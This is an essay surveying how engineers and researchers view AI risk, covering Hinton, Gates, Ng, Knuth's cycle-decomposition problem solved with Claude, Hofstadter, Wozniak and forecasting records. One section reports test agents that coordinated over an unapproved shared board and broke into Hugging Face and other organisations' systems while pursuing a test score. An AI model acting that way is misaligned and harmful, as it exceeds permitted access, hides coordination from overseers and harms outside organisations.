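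Gray objected that this kind of argument works just as well against people who are right. Many people before the Wright brothers wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the brothers for that reason would have lost money. A bettor would have had to check the physics to know which inventors to believe. This is a good reply, though most people can't check the technical arguments about AI themselves, so the behavior of its advocates is bound to influence them.

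Cegłowski ended with the harms he thought people were neglecting: surveillance, people who use AI to exploit others, and careless engineers who build immoral behaviour into automated systems. He compared this neglect to that of imagined physicists in 1945 who worry only about whether an atomic bomb will set the atmosphere on fire, and forget that they are building one.

Cegłowski's example also supports the other side. Before the test, the physicists checked whether it would ignite the atmosphere, because they could not have corrected that mistake afterwards. As Cegłowski said, they trusted their answer because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. No one can do a comparable calculation for an AI system today. Gray argued that people will lose a lot if the problem is hard and they start late, and that they lose little by starting early even if it turns out to be easy.

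### Why Geoffrey Hinton changed his view

Geoffrey Hinton used to think that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. In May 2023 he said he no longer believed this, and announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

In an interview with MIT Technology Review that month, he gave as a reason that GPT-4 seemed to him to know hundreds of times more than any one person, with far fewer connections than a brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and the largest language models of the time had at most about one trillion. He had spent decades trying to make neural networks more like the brain, assuming the brain was better. Now he suspected that backpropagation, which adjusts each connection according to its share of an error, learns better than the brain does.

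He was also struck, as Yudkowsky had been, by how easily computers share knowledge. Thousands of copies of a model can each train on different material and then combine the changes to their connections, so every copy gains what all of them learned.

The argument about sharing is stronger because it depends on a plain fact about computers. The comparison of connections is less convincing because GPT-4 had read vastly more than any person, and a system can store many facts and still learn slowly. Hinton pointed out in reply that a trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples.

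Neither reason shows that such a machine would be hostile. Hinton's argument for that relies on subgoals, the smaller aims a system adopts to reach a larger one. In September 2026 he warned that AI could derive subgoals that led it to want to get rid of people, even if nobody meant any harm, according to NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026). Gray had made a milder form of this argument, saying that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to keep running.

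In November 2026 Hinton spoke of a coming "Chernobyl" for AI. The 1986 reactor accident killed people and alarmed governments, but the world recovered. A disaster on that scale would be far less severe than extinction, and people could learn from it.

### Gates and the one-sentence statement

Bill Gates issued a new warning in September 2026, and he has worried about superintelligence for longer than Hinton has. In January 2015, he told Reddit users that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, which could be good for people. He said they would be intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later, and that he didn't understand why some people weren't concerned. Steve Wozniak also voiced fears about AI that year.

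By 2023 Bill Gates was giving more attention to near-term problems. He wrote in March that machines might run out of control, but that recent advances had not made this problem more urgent. His July essay, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, was mainly about faked videos, cyberattacks, lost jobs, bias and effects on schoolwork. He suggested that governments consider creating a global body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

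Between those two essays, Gates signed the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. The one-sentence statement says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also signed it.

People with quite different views could sign the statement because it gives no probability, date or remedy, and doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus can agree with it as readily as someone who fears that the AI will act on its own.

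### "Pacing the Frontier"

The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is more specific. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI, according to The AI Daily Brief. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Fortune (2026) describes the main requirement as a way to verify that a slowdown is really happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

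A company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so its leaders may want a general slowdown and still keep going at full speed. Countries face the same problem, and opponents of a pause have long argued that it would benefit China. Some experts suggest an agreement modelled on nuclear arms control, but that would run into the verification problem that Joy couldn't solve.

The newsletter Subtle Reality Shift counted 1,224 signatories from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and similar companies. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI. They signed as individuals. The number is large for such a letter, but these companies employ many thousands of people, so it doesn't show what most of their engineers think.

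Pachocki went further in an essay on 6 September, calling for voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry has shared safety standards, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reports. His reason, quoted in Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026), is his belief that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its makers intend, and monitoring means noticing when it doesn't.

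### A resignation and its critics

In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading companies of acting irresponsibly. Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* quotes his warning that they were "racing toward super-intelligent AI" that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. No one can derive such a number from data, so it only indicates how worried Hubinger is.

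Ng said on Bloomberg television that he was "quite dismayed" by these warnings, which he called more science fiction than science. Constantin (2026) notes in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction* that Ng told a US Senate forum the same in 2023. In New Delhi in October, Ng said the motives behind the warnings were to gain publicity, to convince investors that a company's technology must be powerful, and to help persuade governments to restrict the free models that compete with expensive ones.

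These motives could well influence a chief executive. They don't explain the warnings from Hinton, who gave up his job at Google, or from Coxon, who NDTV reports left before his Anthropic shares vested. A warning can also be true even if a company profits from it.

Ng also argued that engineers made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, even though nobody can control an aeroplane perfectly, and that AI is in the middle of the same process. He doesn't deny that there are risks, and both he and Pachocki want better testing and safeguards. They disagree about whether this work can keep up while companies develop AI as fast as they can.

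Aviation became safe partly because engineers investigated crashes. Each crash was terrible for those on board, but everyone else could learn from it. Ng's method will work for AI if failures stay small enough to recover from and grow only gradually, but not if people can't recover from the first really serious one, as Coxon and Hubinger fear. Ng's only reason for ruling that out is that "technology just doesn't work that way". Coxon and Hubinger would have to explain why no smaller disaster would come first and make people stop.

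Jensen Huang, the engineer who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also calls safety an engineering problem, and argues companies can move quickly and pause when a system isn't safe. At a conference where Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown, Huang advised people to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta thinks competition and legal liability already give companies enough reason to be careful. Both arguments depend on a company noticing in time that its system is unsafe.

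### When test agents entered other people's computers

That assumption proved wrong in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, and between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

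METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had approved. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring program worked. Zvi writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models with access to such a board for months and noticed only after the attack.

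Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest of them in April, according to Anadolu Agency.

Some people think the reaction was overblown. Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI hadn't restricted its agents properly and that they followed a logical path to an outside server. He blames journalists for repeating the industry's stories about how powerful its agents are. Ng likewise called the attack a set of "engineering problems to be solved". He said nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it, and he warned against letting a company excuse itself by saying "my rogue AI did it".

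They are right that OpenAI is responsible, but that doesn't make the agents less dangerous. Unlike a hammer, these agents chose a target that nobody had given them. Poor restrictions are also a likely cause of future accidents, because the people who set them up will keep making mistakes.

The incidents weaken some of the earlier reassurances more than others:

- Booch's plug works only if someone knows which machine to unplug. OpenAI needed a week after the attack ended to establish that its own agents were behind it.
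- Booch also separated knowing from doing, and Cegłowski thought that a machine without a body would have to talk people into helping it. The agents acted directly on other computers and didn't have to persuade anyone.
- Cegłowski's lazy roommate is a poor model for agents that pursued a test score into another company's systems. They showed no sign of wanting to conquer the galaxy, but they didn't need such an ambition to do harm.
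- Ng's claim that software won't turn evil survives, because on METR's account the agents were trying to work out a scoring program. It is just less comforting than it was in 2015.

Another of Cegłowski's arguments looks stronger now. In 2016 he said, "We can't even build a secure webcam," and so doubted that anyone could build a superintelligence that stays safe. He meant this as a reason to dismiss the whole project. But companies built powerful AI despite its faults, as Joy had expected, so poor software security is now a reason to worry. We can learn much less from the incidents about Cegłowski's larger dispute with Bostrom, which depends on whether a machine could rapidly improve itself.

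### Which danger does each of them mean?

The table sorts these positions by kind of risk. A dash means the person did not address that risk in the remarks described here.

| Person | Misuse by people | Accidents | Systems outside human control | Other harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng, 2015–2026 | Real, especially cyberattacks | Engineers can fix the causes one by one | Science fiction | Lost jobs |
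| Booch, 2017 and 2026 | Fears billionaires, not lone attackers | People must check an AI's work | Not worried | Less need for human labour |
| Cegłowski, 2016 | Surveillance and exploitation | Careless design | Unlikely | Belief in superintelligence corrupts the industry |
| Gray, 2017 | Real, and related to the larger danger | – | Serious enough to start work early | – |
| Hinton, 2023–2026 | – | Expects a "Chernobyl" | Could want to get rid of people | – |
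| Gates, 2015 and 2023 | Cyberattacks and fakes, but manageable | Bias, but manageable | A concern within decades | Lost jobs |
| Pachocki, 2026 | – | – | No laboratory is ready to keep going at full speed | – |
| Coxon, 2026 | – | – | Could kill everyone by the end of the decade | – |
| Huang, 2026 | – | Companies can pause when a system is unsafe | – | – |

None of the people who discuss misuse denies that it happens. Booch came closest in 2017, when he said that he didn't fear AI in the hands of a lone attacker. He argued that training such a system takes far more resources than an individual has, and that we would see it coming. He was right about the cost of training, but an attacker can download a model that a company has already trained.

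This makes Ng's defence of free models harder to judge than he suggests. A rule against them would protect the companies that sell expensive ones, as he says, and take a useful tool away from researchers and small firms. But once a company releases a model for download, it can't monitor what people do with it or take it back. In his rule for AI-found bugs in Linux, Torvalds already assumes that attackers have such tools. A pause at the leading companies wouldn't affect the models people already have.

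## Who else has changed their mind, and about what?

Geoffrey Hinton changed his mind about the danger of AI. Donald Knuth has said little about danger, but he changed his mind about whether AI can be useful to him. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter now fears machines that he once thought were far off. Steve Wozniak was worried about AI, then reassured, and is apparently worried again.

### Knuth's twenty questions

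In April 2023 Knuth was corresponding with Stephen Wolfram, who had shown him some of ChatGPT's work. Knuth thought of twenty questions while cycling home and asked a graduate student to put them to the chatbot. Knuth (2023) published the questions and answers with his own comments. He wasn't looking for information. He wanted to see what form the answers took, so he made most of the questions test different skills. These are some that went wrong:

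| Question | ChatGPT's answer | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Why does Mathematica give the wrong value for Binomial[-1,-1]? | Mathematica returns 0, which is incorrect | 0 is correct, but Mathematica returns 1 |
| How many chapters are in Leon Uris's novel *The Haj*? | 51 and an epilogue | It has 77 and a prelude, but no epilogue |
| Where and when will the sun be directly overhead in Japan on July 4? | In Kagoshima at noon | Kagoshima is too far north |
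| Write a sentence that contains only 5-letter words | "Silly jokes told with mirth bring mirthful grins." | Three of the eight words have other lengths |
| Write an essay without using the word "the" | A fluent essay in several paragraphs | Only the first paragraph obeys the rule |
| Will the NASDAQ rise on Saturday? | Nobody can predict it with certainty | The market is closed on Saturdays |

Knuth's father had asked ELIZA the question about the sun in 1968, before a trip to Japan, and was disappointed when the program replied, "Why do you ask?"

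Knuth thought ChatGPT's prose was far better than nearly everything people write, and this troubled him. Its answer about *The Haj* read like the best one yet, and almost nobody who didn't know the book would have doubted it. (Knuth's own correction has a slip in it. He wrote that the novel has four parts and then listed five.)

He decided to leave such research to others and work on things that are "authentic and trustworthy". He wrote that the subject was important but "emphatically not for me". He also praised a column by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus on the "terrifying consequences" of these systems, so he had some concern about the danger even then.

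His one remark about the singularity was about fiction. He said novelists had described worlds with superintelligent machines for decades, but he knew of none who had realised that machines that are "0.01% intelligent", and that millions of people can use for almost nothing, would almost surely come first. He didn't say whether he expected the singularity.

### The problem of the three cycles

At the end of February 2026, Knuth learned that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. He wrote in *Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) that he would "one of these days" have to revise his opinions about "generative AI".

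The problem came up while Knuth was writing a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. It concerns a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows, with one point for each triple ijk, where i, j and k run from 0 to m − 1. This gives m³ points. Three arrows leave each point. One adds 1 to i, one to j and one to k, and a number that reaches m goes back to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows among three cycles that each visit every point exactly once before returning to the start. Knuth had a solution for m = 3 and wanted a method for every m above 2.

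A flat version with m = 3 is small enough to write out. It has nine points ij with two arrows from each, so there are 18 arrows to divide between two cycles:

- 00 → 10 → 20 → 21 → 01 → 11 → 12 → 22 → 02 → 00
- 00 → 01 → 02 → 12 → 10 → 11 → 21 → 22 → 20 → 00

The first cycle adds 1 to j if i + j leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and otherwise adds 1 to i. The second cycle always takes the other arrow, so the two never share one. The problem is hard because each cycle must also reach every point, and most rules produce several short loops instead. In three dimensions, each point has six possible arrow assignments, which gives 6²⁷ possibilities for m = 3, or about 10²¹.

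### Who did what

Knuth's friend Filip Stappers had already found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, which made it very likely that a general solution existed. He gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact wording and told it to write down its progress after every program it ran. He had to repeat that instruction many times and restart the session when errors stopped it.

Claude went through 31 "explorations" in about an hour. It tried simple formulas, then an exhaustive search that was too slow, then the flat version above. It used simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer bad steps over time, and found solutions for particular values of m but no general pattern. It then noted, "Need pure math." A promising idea at exploration 27 failed because of a few conflicts, and two explorations later Claude showed that this whole approach was impossible. It then went back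 to an earlier solution from the random search and noticed that the choice at each point depended on very little.

The rule it arrived at uses s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. The table shows which number each cycle raises by 1, in the simplified form that Knuth printed:

| Position | First cycle | Second cycle | Third cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 and j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| s = 0, any other j | k | j | i |
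| s = m − 1 and i = 0 | k | j | i |
| s = m − 1, any other i | j | k | i |
| any other s, and i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| any other s, any other i | j | i | k |

Every row contains i, j and k once each, so no two cycles share an arrow. Stappers tested the rule for all odd m from 3 to 101, and it worked every time.

Knuth proved that it works for every odd m. In the first cycle, i changes only when s is 0 and j is m − 1, and he had to show that the cycle visits all m² points with one value of i before it moves to the next. While i is 0, k increases by 2 modulo m each time the cycle returns to a point with s = 0. These steps reach every value of k if m is odd (for m = 5, k takes the values 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1), but only half of them if m is even.

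He then asked how many such rules exist. He called a solution "Claude-like" if the choice depends only on whether i, j and s are 0, m − 1 or something else. For m = 3 the graph has 11,502 cycles that visit every point, and 996 of them extend in this way to every odd m. Of the 4,554 solutions for m = 3, exactly 760 use only those 996 cycles and give Claude-like solutions for every odd m.

About one solution in six therefore generalises. Someone who listed the solutions for m = 3 and tried each one on m = 5 would soon have succeeded, but only after guessing that the rule needs to distinguish so few cases. Knuth credits Claude with "deducing where to look". Like Andrej Karpathy's nanochat experiment, the task suited an AI agent because a program could quickly check any proposed solution. But Claude also recognised that its random search would never give a general rule, and changed its approach.

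At first, the problem remained unsolved for even values of m. Jacques Aubert and Bernadette Schneider had proved in 1982 that m = 2 has no solution. Claude found solutions for 4, 6 and 8 but no pattern, and when Stappers let it continue, it eventually couldn't write and run its test programs correctly. Other people solved the even case within weeks. Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, used one of OpenAI's GPT models to produce a rule for even m from 8 upwards, and a newer model then wrote a 14-page proof that Knuth called "apparently flawless". Keston Aquino-Michaels, who had GPT and Claude work together, found a much simpler rule for even m.

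*An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph* also gives a simpler rule for odd m, which depends only on s and j. Knuth found it at number 369 in his own list of the 760 and admitted that he would have discovered it if he had looked through them carefully.

### "Help, I'm drowning!"

Knuth (2026) reports more surprises in *Recent News*. GPT-5.4, coached by Stappers and the programmer Tomas Rokicki, improved one of his unpublished notes in three ways. A Korean friend used Claude to find a serious bug in a program that Knuth had put online more than twenty years before.

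In November Knuth announced a "temporary moratorium" on error reports about his books, because AI had led to more of them than he could handle. For decades he has paid at least $2.56 to the first person who reports a genuine error. According to CafeF's *AI khiến huyền thoại lập trình phải kêu cứu* (2026), he won't look at reports sent after 25 November until he has updated the list of known errors for that book. His spot checks had shown that most of the recent reports repeated what other readers had already sent him. Linus Torvalds had the same trouble on the Linux security list.

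The same news page still carries an older request from Knuth, who worried that nobody was checking his hardest exercises and asked readers to tell him if they had read one carefully and found it correct. AI now provides that checking, but Knuth, who is 88, still verifies every report himself.

Knuth has clearly changed his mind about what AI can contribute to mathematics and programming, and the moratorium is not a judgment against AI. The announcement of his December lecture, Stanford University's *Donald Knuth's Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), describes the new tools as "unreliable a year ago" but now "amazingly helpful". These pages do not revise his comment on "terrifying consequences" or address whether a machine thinks as a person does.

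### Hofstadter's collapse of belief

Douglas Hofstadter won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about minds, mathematics and music. His research group wrote programs that solve small analogy puzzles, such as what ijk should become if abc becomes abd. He always thought a machine could in principle match human intelligence, but expected it to take a very long time.

In April 2000, the month Bill Joy's essay appeared, Hofstadter organised a symposium at Stanford on whether robots would replace humanity by 2100, with Joy and Ray Kurzweil among the speakers. He took the question seriously but distrusted Kurzweil's answers. In a 2007 interview with American Scientist, he compared Kurzweil's and Hans Moravec's books to good food blended with dog excrement, because a reader can't separate the solid ideas from the crazy ones. A year later he told another interviewer that Kurzweil's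 longing to escape death had clouded his scientific judgement.

That objection is to Kurzweil's motives, not his forecasts. Hofstadter admitted in the same interview that he had a motive too. He said he would have been very upset if AI had come close to human intelligence in the thirty years since his book, because it would have made him fear that human minds are not deep.

Douglas Hofstadter's fear predates ChatGPT. In the 1990s he was shaken when many listeners at a music school mistook a piece by the composer David Cope's program for real Chopin. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, his former student, describes him telling Google's engineers in 2014 that he was terrified. For years, though, he could point to how little the programs understood. In 2018 he had Google Translate turn his French version of a sentence about a couple's "his and her" cars back into English, and got "his car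 and his car". In 2022 he asked GPT-3 when the Golden Gate Bridge had been moved across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016.

A year later he could no longer reassure himself this way. In an interview published in the summer of 2023, he said that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he thought about it every day. He gave three main reasons. First, machines had passed one supposedly distant goal after another, from chess and Go to translation and answering hard questions. Second, they were much faster than he was and knew far more. Third, he had long argued that a mind depends on loops, in which a system perceives and acts on itself. A language model sends signals through its network in only one direction, and he couldn't see how such a design could produce anything like thought, yet it seemed to.

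The last point troubled him more than it needed to. A language model runs in one direction to produce each word, but it then takes that word as part of its input for the next one. This is a kind of loop, so his theory may have held up better than he thought.

Hofstadter's fear also differs from Hinton's. He thought it conceivable that machines would destroy humanity, but he didn't explain how. He dwelt more on the prospect that they would become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches, which could happen even if they never harmed anybody.

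Hofstadter still did not admire the machines' work. That July he wrote in The Atlantic about an essay GPT-4 had produced in his name, on why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He said it sounded nothing like him and got his reasons wrong. This didn't contradict his alarm, which was about how fast the systems were improving.

### Wozniak's turns

In March 2015 Wozniak told the Australian Financial Review that the future was "scary and very bad for people". He had once dismissed Kurzweil's forecasts but now thought they were coming true. He expected machines to think faster than people and to get rid of the slow humans so that companies would run more efficiently.

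By June he no longer had this fear. At a conference in Austin he said that machines that intelligent would know they had to preserve nature, and that people are part of nature. He also said that machines would look after us as we look after pets, and that it would take hundreds of years anyway. He meant the remark about pets to be comforting, though it sounds like a warning. It isn't very comforting, because people also know that they should preserve nature and have still driven many species to extinction.

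In January 2018 he told an audience in Stockholm that AI didn't scare him at all. This time he had a better reason: faster chips alone would not make machines think as people do. Language models then came much closer to human conversation than he had expected, although they needed new methods as well as faster chips.

In March 2023 Wozniak signed an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control. In a BBC interview that May, he raised a more modest concern, that criminals could use AI to write more convincing scams. He wanted companies to label what AI produces and a person to take responsibility for publishing it. He still doubted that AI would replace people, because it has no emotions. So he had not returned to his fear of early 2015, but he had a new one about misuse.

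In October 2025 Wozniak signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement concerns machines that outperform people at nearly everything, which is much closer to his original fear. He does not appear to have explained why he signed. He may have become afraid again, or he may still consider superintelligence remote and see no harm in banning it.

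### What moved each of them

Knuth was won over by a result in his own field that he could check line by line, and Torvalds by AI's help with his own code. Such experience is good evidence of what a system can do, but little evidence of what it might do unasked. That may be why neither man's view of the danger has visibly changed.

The general fluency of language models changed Hofstadter's mind and, to a large extent, Hinton's. Each had a theory of how minds work, and the models did things that his theory had led him not to expect. Knuth saw the same fluency in 2023, but it didn't change his mind because he judged ChatGPT by whether its answers were right. Hofstadter was asking what such a machine should be able to do at all, so even a wrong answer was unsettling if it was well written.

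Wozniak seems to have changed his mind in response to public events rather than any particular technical result. He first responded to the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, which he cited in 2015, and later to the arrival of chatbots and the scams they made easier. We can learn more from his interviews, where he usually gave a reason, than from his two signatures.

### Those who held firm or went the other way

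People who change their minds make news, so a list of them gives a lopsided picture. Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Bengio also became alarmed in 2023, and cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades or more to between five and twenty years. LeCun, who knew the technology as well as they did, called the fear that AI would take over the world "preposterously ridiculous". He has consistently argued that language models don't understand the physical world, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company that would build systems that do.

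Rodney Brooks hasn't changed his mind either, but others can check his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a dated list of them, which he reviews every New Year. He expected the next big thing in AI after deep learning to arrive between 2023 and 2027 and to come from already published research. Language models fit that description well, but he still doesn't expect the singularity.

Some engineers have become less positive about AI through using it or dealing with people who do. In November 2026, Lorenzo Stoakes gave up part of his work reviewing Linux's memory management because of careless AI-made patches. These had gone from occasional to about half of what he received, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. He complained about the workload and did not claim that AI is incapable or likely to escape control.

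Sam Altman's tone about the danger has softened. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI launched, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. *The Gentle Singularity*, which he wrote ten years later while running OpenAI, is mostly about abundance. But it also says that serious safety problems remain, and he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction between the two essays, so his emphasis has changed more than his position.

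Ilya Sutskever has changed his mind about how AI progress happens. He helped build the neural network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, and at OpenAI he was among the strongest believers in training ever larger models. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the "age of scaling" had lasted from about 2020 to 2025, and that further progress would again depend on new ideas. He still expected a machine that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, within five to twenty years, though a sceptic could cite his remarks about scaling as evidence that progress is slowing.

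## How much weight does an engineer's opinion deserve?

Much of what engineers say about AI is forecasting, including Sutskever's range of five to twenty years. They became famous for building things, which is a different skill from forecasting. We can judge how well that skill carries over by checking the dates that well-known people predicted in the past, and by comparing their views with those of researchers whom reporters rarely interview.

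### What building software teaches

Engineers know from experience how complex systems fail, but that isn't enough to predict what AI will do. Bill Joy and Linus Torvalds both expected software to be unreliable, and they based opposite forecasts on that expectation.

Engineers also know how slowly people adopt new technology. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that software typically takes twenty years or more to spread, even though an extra copy costs almost nothing. Bell Labs began work on Unix in 1969 and Torvalds began Linux in 1991, but Microsoft adopted Linux only in 2012. Technologies that reshaped the economy, such as household electricity and shipping containers, took more than fifty years. When a reader suggested that these cycles might be getting shorter, Brooks called that the "this time is different" mistake.

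History supports Brooks on how soon AI will replace most office workers. His time scales are less useful for judging danger, because AI can be dangerous before businesses reorganise around it. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test.

Building software doesn't teach anyone to forecast. *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) summarises psychological research on when experts judge well. They do best when a task repeats, when they can break it into parts and, above all, when they soon learn whether they were right. Programmers get this feedback on their code all day, because compilers and tests report many mistakes within seconds, but they may wait decades to learn whether a forecast about human-level AI was right.

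Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish "grind" from "insight". A manager can often estimate how long a familiar kind of work will take, but nobody can predict when a mathematician will have the idea that proves a famous conjecture. Ray Kurzweil's forecasts of computer hardware are about grind. John Carmack's 60 percent chance of success by 2030 depends on insight, since he thinks a handful of ideas are still missing. The weak point of a forecast based on grind is that the forecaster has to show that no new ideas are needed.

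Listening only to people who work on machine learning would exclude Torvalds, Joy and Steve Wozniak, who made their names in other kinds of computing, but it wouldn't settle how dangerous AI is. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun share a prize for the same work and disagree about the danger. Armstrong and Sotala argue that when experts with the same training reach opposite conclusions, the conclusions don't come from the training. That is a little too strong, because one expert may have applied the training better, though an outsider can't easily tell which.

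### Forecasts with a date

The table gives some well-known forecasts in their original words, with the result as of late 2026. It includes Alan Turing's forecast because its deadline has passed.

| Forecaster | Original wording | Deadline | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | After five minutes, a judge won't have "more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification" | About 2000 | Missed by more than twenty years |
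| Good, 1965 | "within the twentieth century, an ultraintelligent machine will be built" | End of 2000 | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years" | 2038 | Open; no such robots yet |
| Vinge, 1993 | "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030" | End of 2030 | Open; right that it wouldn't come before 2005 |
| Kurzweil | "a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029" | End of 2029 | Open; his bet with Mitch Kapor is unsettled |
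| Kurzweil, 2005 | "I set the date for the Singularity … as 2045" | 2045 | Open |

Both forecasts whose deadlines have passed were too early. I. J. Good called his only "more probable than not", so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. No superhuman intelligence existed by 2023, though one could argue that he predicted only the means to create it.

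Hans Moravec's predictions illustrate the difference between grind and insight. In the same book, he estimated that matching a human mind would take about ten trillion operations per second, and he expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2030. Graphics cards that cost less than $1,000 passed it around 2017, more than ten years early, but robots still did not have human intelligence.

The table contains only people who expected a lot from AI, because sceptics rarely give dates. Torvalds never said what year exponential growth would end, so nobody can prove his S-curve prediction wrong. Kurzweil deserves some credit for making claims that can be tested.

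### A sceptic who keeps score

Unlike most sceptics, Rodney Brooks makes dated forecasts, and he has reviewed them every year since 2018. He predicts that an event will happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime, which for this purpose ends in 2050.

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) judged that his forecasts had held up pretty well, and that when he was wrong he had mostly been "a little too optimistic". For example, he had expected companies to offer a conversational agent with long-term memory by 2025, and marked this as a miss because language models keep no lasting memory of their own. A more generous judge might have accepted chatbots that save notes about their users. He also admitted that he was lucky with his date for the next big thing in AI and had no idea it would be language models.

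Brooks settled seven more forecasts, some of them early, in his latest review, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (July 2026). He had predicted that before 2028 no robot would help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and that none in regular use would carry a parcel from a van to inside a front door. He counted both predictions as correct because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either ability. He also recorded a miss on his prediction that tourist flights to the edge of space would run more than once a week by 2026. Nineteen forecasts remain open, none due before 2030.

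This is a good record, but it was easier to achieve than it looks. Of the 20 dates in his table on robots and AI, 13 are marked "no earlier than". Such a forecast is wrong only if the technology arrives before the date, and new technology usually arrives late. Someone who knew nothing about robots and predicted delays for everything would also have done well.

Brooks also grades his own predictions. He uses the label "hemming and hawing" when a product looks like the one he thought was far off but, in his view, isn't. He applies it to driverless taxis because people still help the cars remotely. His reason is fair, but a forecaster who decides afterwards what counts has an advantage. In 2010 Kurzweil judged 86 percent of a set of his own predictions correct, while volunteers Armstrong later recruited marked fewer than half of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 as true.

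Brooks's list has no date for a singularity or an AI catastrophe, and most of it concerns cars, robots and spacecraft. The list is therefore a much better reason to trust him about robots in the home than about software that does research.

He knows the danger of straying from his own field. When he drew up the list, Bitcoin cost about $13,000, which he thought was insane. He nearly included a prediction of when it would fall to $200, but left it out because he had no expertise in the subject. Bitcoin later rose above $100,000.

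### Do experts forecast AI better than other people?

Armstrong and Sotala tried to answer this question with a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. They used the 95 forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. They classified 62 of the forecasts as expert, counting software developers as well as AI researchers as experts, and the other 33 as non-expert.

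The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. AI was 16 to 25 years away in 34 percent of expert predictions and 39 percent of non-expert ones. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The paper concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. It also found little support for the popular joke that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from death, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

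The comparison of experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, but not who was an expert. One possible entry for the method was "expert authority", which roughly meant an expert's intuition without further reasons, and exactly 62 predictions had that entry. Brooks, Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared on both sides of the comparison because they had sometimes given reasons and sometimes not. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake.

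Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the forecaster's actual field. The last column comes from AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned-up version with 65 predictions.

| Group | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working on AGI | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
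| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

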